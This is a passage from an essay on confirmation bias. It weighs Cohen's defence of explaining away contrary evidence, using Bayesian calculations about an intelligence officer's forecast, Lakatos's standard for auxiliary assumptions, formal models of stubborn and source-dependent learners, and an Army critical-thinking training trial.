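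Papakonstantinou and colleagues take this as a sign that people use auxiliary assumptions to avoid changing their beliefs. The first experiment is weak evidence for that. Nobody in it rejected the news about Tom's career, since the experimenters had presented it as a fact. Most people had to give up their original guess, but they kept trusting the description. Whether they were right to trust it depends on whether a poor personality test is more probable than an orderly, unsociable man who wants to teach, and people could reasonably disagree about that. The experiments do show that people readily produce the kind of assumption Cohen had in mind, but they didn't test whether anyone then counted the conflicting report as support for their earlier belief.

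### Motives and prior beliefs

Someone might undervalue contrary evidence because they want their belief to be true, which psychologists call motivated reasoning, or simply because they think it is true. The distinction matters for the officer because, of the two, only a strong prior belief can be a good reason to doubt a source.

The effects of belief and feeling are hard to separate, since people tend to have strong feelings about the same things they have strong opinions about. In Bardolph and Coulson's experiment, students with stronger feelings showed more bias in their ratings, but their feelings predicted no additional bias once the analysis allowed for their opinions. In 1993, Jonathan Koehler gave people weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues, in which they can have had little at stake, and then showed them studies. According to MacCoun, they rated the studies that agreed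 with their new beliefs more highly, and more so if the beliefs were strong. Because Koehler had supplied the beliefs, background knowledge can't explain this result, though it might explain the result of the USS Iowa experiment. Prior belief therefore seems to be enough to make people discount contrary evidence, though wishes may well add to the effect.

The question was still open in 2026. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, finds the evidence for motivated reasoning compelling but describes the debate as far from settled. Rigoli offers a model in which the mind first works out a probability by Bayes' rule and then, unconsciously, chooses the belief with the highest expected value, much as Pascal recommended believing in God. Suppose the evidence gives a claim a probability of 20%, and accepting it is worth 10 if it is true and 2 if it is false. The expected value of accepting it is

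$$0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 2 = 3.6$$

If the expected value of accepting a claim is 3.6 and that of accepting its opposite is only 2, the person will believe the claim, although they have in effect calculated that it is probably false. Their confidence is the difference between the two values, 1.6.

An experimenter could test the model directly by keeping the evidence the same and changing what people stand to gain from a belief. Their confidence should change if Rigoli is right, and stay the same if they only follow Bayes' rule. Rigoli also considers the model broadly consistent with the backfire effect, but the formula alone doesn't produce that effect. As long as each belief is worth more when it is true, evidence against a claim always lowers confidence in it. For confidence to rise, the evidence would also have to change what the beliefs are worth to a person, for instance by making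 them feel that more was at stake.

### The missing standard

We can call any of these results irrational only if we can say what a rational person would have done. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, point out that psychologists use "bias" for many things, from mere selectivity to outright distortion, and that the standards for judging them are hard to specify. They argue that it isn't enough to show that something occasionally goes wrong.

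Jess Whittlestone reached a similar view in a PhD thesis on confirmation bias, *The importance of making assumptions*. Whittlestone found most of the usual evidence much less convincing than it had first seemed, because many studies never specify which standard people are supposed to have violated or what a better judgment would have been. Whittlestone also came to think that prior beliefs may often be a useful influence. Advice to be more open-minded is hard to follow, because setting assumptions aside takes great effort, if it is possible at all, and nobody can reason without any.

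The criticism clearly applies to the ratings in the death-penalty experiment. Supporters rated the contrary study's quality at −1.6, and nobody can say what the rating should have been. If they had good reason to believe in deterrence, they also had some reason to suspect a study that found none. The criticism applies less to the Army analysts. The experimenters judged the reports to be evenly balanced, and by that rough standard the analysts' confidence should not have risen. But the analysts might have had grounds for judging the balance differently.

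Some older research did have a clear standard. In the 1960s, as Hahn and Harris describe, psychologists showed people chips drawn from one of two bags. One bag might hold 60% red chips and 40% blue, and the other the reverse. Bayes' rule determines exactly how confident people should be about which bag the chips came from. Someone who thinks the bags equally probable and sees eight red chips and four blue should be 84% confident of the mostly red bag. People's confidence moved in the right direction but not far enough, which the psychologists called *conservatism*.

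Conservatism, the tendency to respond too little to all evidence, complicates the case against the officer. A conservative person will underreact to contrary evidence without being partial to any belief. If an officer's own figures imply a fall in confidence from 90% to 69%, and the officer's confidence falls only to 80%, the cause could be confirmation bias or ordinary conservatism. To tell which, one would have to know whether the officer also responds too little to supporting evidence. In the experiments with chips, people also showed something closer to partiality. They didn't always return to their starting point when conflicting draws should have cancelled out.

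In some of these studies, people also estimated how probable various draws were. Their conclusions fitted their own estimates better than they fitted the true probabilities. Part of their apparent error came from misjudging how strong the evidence was, and they reasoned fairly well from that misjudgment. Most experiments on contrary evidence don't rule out this possibility.

### A more decisive experiment

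An experiment on the officer's question would need to record people's assumptions before they see the evidence. Each participant would state how probable the hypothesis is, and how probable each result would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. The experimenter would then assign the results at random and ask for the new probability. A participant with the officer's original figures should end at 69% after the contrary result. One who ended at 80% would have given the result less weight than their own figures imply, and one who ended above 90% would be more confident than before they saw it.

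People may feel bound by the figures they write down, which could change what they do. A second group could therefore state only a prior and how probable they think each result is. If the experimenter then draws results with those probabilities, average confidence should stay the same, by conservation of expected evidence. Suppose everyone starts at 60% and thinks the two results are equally likely. If those who see the favourable result rise to 75% and those who see the contrary one fall only to 55%, the average rises to 65%, a gain of five points that the evidence can't justify. Nobody has to estimate a likelihood for this test, and it detects discounting as well as reversal. Conservatism alone would not produce the gain, because it would shrink the rise as well as the fall.

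Cohen could still say that participants in the first group had reassessed their assumptions, as he thinks they may. The experimenter should therefore ask for the likelihoods and the prior again afterwards, along with the reasons for any change. A third group could hear those reasons without knowing the result. Suppose "the sensors may have missed the guns" leads people who don't know what the plane found to raise their estimate of the chance of seeing no guns from 0.2 to 0.25. If people who know it found nothing raise theirs to 0.4, the result has influenced a judgment that should depend only on the sensors.

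The most informative study would compare how people respond to welcome and unwelcome results. People are doing what Cohen describes if they reassess their assumptions equally often after both, and sometimes in ways that count against their own view. If they reassess only after unwelcome results, and always in favour of what they already believed, they are following a policy they could have foreseen.

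## Whether the habit corrects itself

Cohen predicts that someone who has to explain away more and more evidence will eventually find it simpler to drop the belief. A mistaken officer would therefore correct the mistake. Cohen's defence depends heavily on this prediction, because he lets people revise any uncertain assumption and sets no limit on how often they do so.

### Tests that can only confirm

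The prediction comes from Cohen's reply to a puzzle about how people gather evidence. In 1983, as he reports, Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom, in *Hypothesis Evaluation From a Bayesian Perspective*, described people as seeking tests that they will read as confirming a hypothesis whatever the result. Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988), in *Heuristics and biases in diagnostic reasoning*, suggested what attracts people to questions that are unlikely to change their minds. By Cohen's account, people preferred ones that would probably get a "yes" if the favoured explanation was correct. An officer who expects an attack would be doing this by asking whether the enemy has troops in its front line. The answer will be yes before an attack, but it will be yes in a quiet week too. (People don't always choose so badly. In other studies, those who could choose between questions like this and informative ones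 preferred the informative ones.)

Baron and colleagues judged the questions by their *value of information*, which is how much better a person can expect to do by deciding after the answer instead of before it. Suppose the officer can recommend striking first. A needless strike would cost 40 units, and failing to strike before a real attack would cost 10, so striking makes sense only if an attack is more than 80% probable. With Cohen's original figures the officer is 90% confident and should strike, at an expected cost of 0.1 × 40, or 4. If the reconnaissance plane flies first, the officer can strike on seeing guns and wait on seeing none. That leaves a 2% chance of a needless strike and an 18% chance of waiting wrongly:

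$$0.02 \times 40 + 0.18 \times 10 = 2.6$$

The flight is therefore worth 1.4 units. But an officer who would become 98.5% confident if the guns were missing will strike regardless of what the plane finds. For that officer, the expected loss stays at 4 and the flight is worth nothing.

Cohen concedes that paying for such a test seems irrational, but he doubts that Baron's participants made this mistake. The figures in the model may have been wrong, and a result that someone explains away today may matter later, once there are too many excuses to believe.

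The standard model can accommodate part of this. Suppose an officer is 99% confident of an attack, and each flight that finds no guns has the likelihood ratio from Cohen's second assessment, 0.4/0.6 or two-thirds. One such flight lowers confidence only to 98.5%, so it wouldn't stop the strike. Eight independent ones would lower it to 79%, which would stop it. A flight that is worthless by itself can therefore be valuable as part of a series, and anyone who calculates the value of each flight separately will miss this.

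Cohen goes further, however. He imagines a person who reads every one of the results as confirming, and writes that the "cumulative effect of all this 'confirming' evidence is, finally, a disconfirmation". That can't be right if the person has read the results correctly. The likelihood ratio for a series is the product of the ratios for its items, each calculated in light of the items before it:

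$$\frac{P(E_1, \dots, E_n \mid H)}{P(E_1, \dots, E_n \mid \text{not-}H)} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(E_i \mid H, E_1, \dots, E_{i-1})}{P(E_i \mid \text{not-}H, E_1, \dots, E_{i-1})}$$

If a person reads every piece of evidence as favoring the hypothesis, each Bayes factor is above 1, and so is their product. The series can count against the hypothesis only if at least one item did too, and the person must go back and recognize this. Someone who only discounts contrary evidence is in a better position, because they still count it slightly against the hypothesis, and small amounts of doubt can add up.

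### Twelve empty reports

Suppose the officer who is 99% confident (odds of 99 to 1) keeps receiving independent reports that no guns are in view. Each report multiplies the odds by two-thirds. A second officer gets the same reports but reconsiders after each one, as Cohen's officer did, and finds some reason to return to 99% before the next.

| Empty reports | Odds on an attack | First officer's confidence | Second officer's confidence |
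|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 66 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 19.6 | 95% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 3.9 | 79% | 98.5% |
| 11 | 1.1 | 53% | 98.5% |
| 12 | 0.76 | 43% | 98.5% |

The first officer thinks an attack is probable until the twelfth report and improbable after it. The second would still be 98.5% confident after a hundred reports. Each return from 98.5% to 99% seems small enough to need hardly any reason, but it multiplies the odds by 1.5. Twelve returns multiply the odds by about 130, and the officer would presumably want a very good reason for an increase that large.

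Cohen's prediction therefore holds only for people who remember what they have explained away. He came close to saying so in his 1993 chapter in Klein and colleagues' book, where he recommends that people keep track of such evidence, or of their accumulated doubt, and look for another hypothesis once it grows large enough. He thinks people are more likely to fail at this under time pressure. The record also has to include how strong each report would have been at face value, because twelve entries that just read "no guns, poor visibility, disregard" can't be added into a total.

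The twelve reports would be much weaker evidence if they shared a fault. Suppose the officer had given a 10% chance to the plane's camera being broken, and a broken camera never shows guns. To keep the likelihoods for a single report at 0.4 and 0.6, a working camera must show no guns a third of the time before an attack and five-ninths of the time otherwise. After twelve empty reports, the officer should still be 99% confident of an attack, but also almost certain that the camera is broken, because a broken camera explains all twelve at once. If a technician then finds that the camera works, the reports count as independent evidence again, and the officer's confidence in an attack should drop to 18%.

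This resembles the sudden changes of mind that Cohen described in 1993. He contrasted them with the continual small adjustments of Bayesian models, but here an ordinary Bayesian calculation produces one. The change also depends on memory, because an officer who has forgotten the reports, or forgotten that they depended on the camera, will see no reason to revise the forecast after hearing the technician's news.

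### Anomalies in science

Cohen's examples of belated rejection are the scientific revolutions that Kuhn described in 1962. Kuhn thought that scientists rightly set most anomalies aside, since every theory has some. A crisis begins when anomalies persist, multiply or affect something fundamental, and even then scientists rarely abandon a theory until they have another to replace it. A Bayesian reason for waiting is that a likelihood ratio requires an estimate of how probable the anomaly would be if the theory were false, and that estimate is mostly guesswork until someone proposes an alternative.

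Kuhn's history is weaker support for Cohen than it seems. Scientists publish their anomalies, so a young researcher can count failures that an older one has explained away. Kuhn quoted the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths triumph because their opponents eventually die. If Planck was right, a science can correct itself even though many of its members never change their minds. An officer working alone, with no published record and no successor, may never be corrected.

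Lakatos tried to provide a standard that Kuhn had not. He allowed scientists to change the assumptions protecting a theory's core only if the changes predicted something new and some of those predictions came true. He called a series of such changes *progressive*. If the changes only accommodated past failures, the series was *degenerating*.

The discovery of Neptune is the model of a progressive change. Leverrier's assumption of an eighth planet explained the orbit of Uranus and also let astronomers work out where to look for the new planet. In 1846 Johann Galle found it on his first night of searching, within about one degree of the predicted position. A planet placed at random around the zodiac would be that close about once in 180 times. If Leverrier's reasoning gave even a 50% chance of such a close match, the discovery had a likelihood ratio of about 90. This support for Newton's mechanics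 was many times stronger than the evidence against it from the orbit of Uranus.

Leverrier also assumed there was a planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit, which gave astronomers a place to look, and an amateur soon reported seeing it cross the Sun. But later searches failed to establish that it existed. Its supporters could then have said that it was too small or too close to the Sun's glare to see, but that would only have rescued the idea. Lakatos's standard therefore separates Vulcan from Neptune only after astronomers have looked for both planets.

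The officer can still use the standard by asking what else should be true if the guns are camouflaged. There might be tracks leading into a wood, or deliveries of shells to an apparently empty field. If the officer looks and finds them, there is some reason to trust the assumption. If the officer can't think of anything else it implies, or doesn't want to look, the assumption only protects the original belief from the evidence. The standard's main weakness is that Lakatos set no deadline. He accepted that a degenerating programme might recover, and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, no one can use the standard to decide when to give up on a programme.

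### Evidence that no longer counts

In Rabin and Schrag's model, an agent who misreads evidence can, if sufficiently biased, become certain of a falsehood even with unlimited evidence. *Interpretive Blindness* (Asher and Hunter, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion about people who depend on what others tell them, for whom the important assumption is which source to trust.

Their learner can't observe the facts and follows one source, such as a news channel. Each report the learner believes makes the channel seem more trustworthy, which makes the next report more believable. In their example, the learner starts out 60% confident that the source is trustworthy. Each new report has a probability of 80% if the source is trustworthy and 20% if it isn't, so each one multiplies the odds by four. The learner's confidence rises to 86% after the first report, 96% after the second and 99% after the third.

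Asher and Hunter point out that this can happen even if the new instalments only repeat the old ones. A listener who recognized a repeat would give it a likelihood ratio close to 1, so this part of the process is another case of double counting. The effect is large, because a listener who counts ten repeats as new evidence would need ten independent contrary reports of equal strength to cancel them out.

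The blindness follows when the learner also treats the channel's silence as a denial. The more they trust the channel, the less they believe anything it hasn't reported. Asher and Hunter prove that the learner's belief in a rival source's reports then tends towards zero, and that the learner can never learn a hypothesis whose only evidence comes from that rival. Contrary evidence can't correct the learner's background beliefs, because those beliefs make the learner discount it.

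These conditions are strict, since few people follow only one source and take everything it omits to be false, and belief reaches zero only after infinitely many instalments. People could also judge sources by their consistency, their record of predictions or their agreement with others. Asher and Hunter doubt that this is enough when a source is *argumentatively complete*, meaning that it can answer any doubt raised about it. Such a source can attack these standards as well as the evidence. Their example is a skilful climate denier who always finds some way to undercut careful science.

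The officer's log has the same problem. If the officer decides at the outset that an ally's reports are worthless and records each at a ratio of 1, the log will be complete but the total doubt will still be zero. Someone who doesn't share the officer's opinion of the ally would have to add up the doubt.

*Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision* (Papadamos and Gierasimczuk, 2023) studies agents who are merely stubborn. An agent starts with a list of possible states of the world, ranked by plausibility, and receives only true information. An ordinary agent can rule out every state that conflicts with what it learns. A stubborn agent ignores information that contradicts a favoured belief until it has received the same information a set number of times.

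Papadamos and Gierasimczuk prove that stubborn agents can identify the truth in strictly fewer situations than ordinary ones. Their counterexample has four possible states. An agent that needs to hear a fact more than once never revises its beliefs if each fact arrives only once. In their simulations, which used about five states and randomly chosen levels of stubbornness, ordinary agents that ruled out states found the truth in 94% to 98% of cases, and stubborn ones did worse.

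However, stubbornness does no permanent harm if every fact keeps being repeated, because the agent counts the reports it ignores and eventually hears each fact often enough to respond. This is the nearest thing to a proof of Cohen's prediction, but the agent counts each kind of report separately. Suppose a stubborn officer needs three reports of the same thing before responding, and hears one report that there are no guns, one that there is no radio traffic and one that there is no bridging equipment. The officer would ignore all three, whereas the running total of doubt that Cohen recommends would combine them.

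### Choosing sources that agree

The opposite view is that favouring agreeable evidence helps people reach the truth. In *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, Brody, Friston, Meister and Pothos derive this preference from the aim of making as few errors as possible. They study how people choose evidence, not how they interpret it. Their example is someone choosing among newspapers to decide which of two hypotheses about energy prices is correct.

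Each newspaper has a position θ, expressed as an angle, and so does each hypothesis. If hypothesis *k* is true, the probability that the newspaper answers "yes" is

$$\cos^2 \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_k)$$

The reader picks the newspaper least likely to leave them with the wrong hypothesis. A reader with no opinion should choose one midway between the extremes. As the reader becomes more confident of one hypothesis, the best choice is a newspaper closer to it.

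If δ is the angle between the hypotheses and *p* is the reader's initial probability for one of them, the chance of error after *n* well-chosen readings is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \sqrt{1 - 4p(1-p)\cos^{2n}\tfrac{1}{2}\delta}\right)$$

With δ at 45 degrees, an angle the paper uses, a reader who starts at 50% has a 31% chance of error after one reading and 5% after ten. Ten independent readings of the neutral newspaper would leave an 11% chance of error. The reader also needs little memory, because their confidence depends only on the number of readings and the latest answer.

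The formula comes from quantum probability, a mathematical framework from physics that some psychologists apply to judgment without assuming that the brain is physically quantum. The framework requires that the newspapers have no joint probability distribution, meaning a single set of probabilities for what they would all report together, and reading them in a different order can lead to a different conclusion. The advantage of agreeable sources depends on real newspapers' answers following this formula. People's judgments do sometimes depend on order, but that doesn't establish that the newspapers' answers follow it.

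Another consequence of the formula matters more for the officer. A newspaper aligned exactly with a hypothesis always answers "yes" if the hypothesis is true, so a single "no" would refute the hypothesis. With the same angle, a reader who is 90% confident and chooses the best newspaper will rise to about 92% after a "yes" and fall to about 8% after a "no". It is sensible to choose a source that is likely to agree and then take its disagreement extremely seriously, but this is nearly the reverse of explaining a contrary report away. Someone who reads only friendly newspapers and explains away their occasional bad news gets none of the benefit.

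The model also assumes that every source is genuine, meaning that it carries some signal of the truth plus unbiased noise. Brody and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation bias becomes dangerous if a source sets out to mislead. The self-promoting source that Asher and Hunter describe may well do so.

One of their examples does support Cohen. A reader is 70% confident in a hypothesis and has only two newspapers to choose from. One reduces the chance of error from 30% to 27%. The other provides nearly twice as much information, by the standard measure, but leaves the chance of error at 30%, because the reader would choose the same hypothesis whatever it reported. So a source can be informative without affecting the reader's current decision, and its information can still affect a later one, provided the reader updates on it.

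### Cohen's decision aid

Cohen's 1989 paper describes the Self-Reconciling Evidential Database, a computer program meant to help intelligence analysts keep track of their assumptions. The analyst first enters the normal interpretation of a piece of evidence, such as "trucks are moving up, so an attack is likely", and then lists exceptions, conditions under which that interpretation would fail. The program treats each exception as false until there is direct evidence for it or the interpretation conflicts with other evidence. If there is a conflict, the program measures how serious it is and how much each assumption contributes to it. The analyst can then drop an assumption, look for more information, add exceptions or become less confident in a belief that had seemed firm.

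This provides much of what the second officer lacked. The assumptions are recorded, and a conflict prompts the analyst to re-examine them, including those that support the favoured forecast. It is also meant to restrain analysts in Cohen's "hot" mode by letting them act on an assumption for now while knowing they can retract it later.

To find the exceptions, the analyst imagines learning from an infallible crystal ball that the evidence is accurate but the conclusion is false, and has to explain how that could be. The analyst then has to suppose that this explanation is wrong and find another, and so on. In interviews with Army intelligence officers, this often produced new ideas after direct questions had stopped doing so. One analyst who had given a conclusion a probability of 1 used the crystal ball to come up with eight exceptions, and gave them an average probability of 0.31.

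These figures are hard to reconcile. If any of the eight exceptions would make the conclusion false, the conclusion can't be more than 69% probable, since at least one exception has a probability of 31% or more. If the exceptions are independent, it can't be more than about 5% probable:

$$(1 - 0.31)^8 \approx 0.05$$

Some of the exceptions might only have weakened the conclusion, and the analyst may have overrated possibilities that had just taken effort to imagine. Either way, the original certainty didn't reflect what the analyst knew. Like Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, the method makes people consider how they could be wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that they will weigh each possibility correctly.

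### Briefing and training

Simpler remedies may also help. In his 1993 chapter, Cohen reports that Martin Tolcott and Freeman Marvin reduced the bias just by briefing people on it. In later work by Tolcott and colleagues, people who had to select their own evidence were less likely to interpret conflicting items as confirming than people who were given evidence. Cohen suggests that choosing the evidence made them care more about testing the hypothesis. If so, choosing evidence becomes harmful only when people choose tests that can't count against their hypothesis.

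Cohen, Freeman and colleagues (1996) report the most detailed trial in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*. They gave 29 Army officers 90 minutes of training and compared them with eight officers who spent the time on other tasks. The training began with the crystal ball method. In one class, an officer had been certain where an enemy would cross a river, and the method produced nine ways he could be wrong. For example, the enemy might have no bridging equipment or might not need to cross at all. The class then considered which of these they could dismiss, which they could check and which they would have to plan for.

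The second half dealt with surprises, where the crystal ball shows that the forecast is correct despite a contrary event. If the enemy has bombed a bridge on its own expected route, perhaps it did so by mistake, or has better bridging equipment than anyone thought. Cohen and colleagues taught that a forecast is no more reliable than the best of these explanations, though strictly it can be as probable as at least one of them being true. They also taught that one explanation covering several surprises is better than a separate excuse for each, but warned against attributing everything to a master plan of deception.

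If the explanations became implausible, the officers were to set the forecast aside and ask what would best explain the surprises on their list. They then also had to explain the evidence that had supported the old forecast. Cohen's earlier defence left out this recount.

The test concerned an invasion of an imaginary island. Officers rated how far they agreed with an assessment, such as that the islanders would support an American landing, then read more information and rated it again. The results were mixed:

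| Measure | Trained | Untrained | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments per answer | 2.3 | 1.6 | No |
| Quality of arguments (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 2.8 | No |
| Arguments with no bearing on the assessment | 25% | 39% | Yes |
| Agreement with a senior expert, best problem (up to 5) | 3.7 | 2.1 | Yes |

The trained officers agreed overall with the expert, a retired general, significantly more than the untrained officers did on two of the eight problems. He had predicted before the analysis that one of the two would show the effect most clearly, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But he and a second expert agreed only moderately. The two groups of officers also served at different bases, so training may not explain all of the difference between them.

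Cohen and colleagues could look for confirmation bias in five of the problems. On one, untrained officers tended to read the new information as favouring what they already thought, and the training significantly reduced this. On three others, officers who had agreed with an assessment lowered their agreement after mixed information, while those who had disagreed hardly changed their view. Cohen and colleagues call this a disconfirmation bias, and on two of these problems the training seemed to reduce it, though not significantly. They conclude that the training helped officers judge explanations more accurately, so that they explained away contrary evidence when that was reasonable and accepted it when it wasn't. That would be the best outcome for Cohen's approach, but the support for it is weak, since only one of the three apparent reductions in bias was significant.

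Each problem also had only one round of new information. Such a test couldn't reveal the second officer's mistake, because both officers are 98.5% confident after one empty report. A test would need something like twelve rounds to show whether people who had learned to list their surprises would give up a false forecast sooner than people who hadn't.
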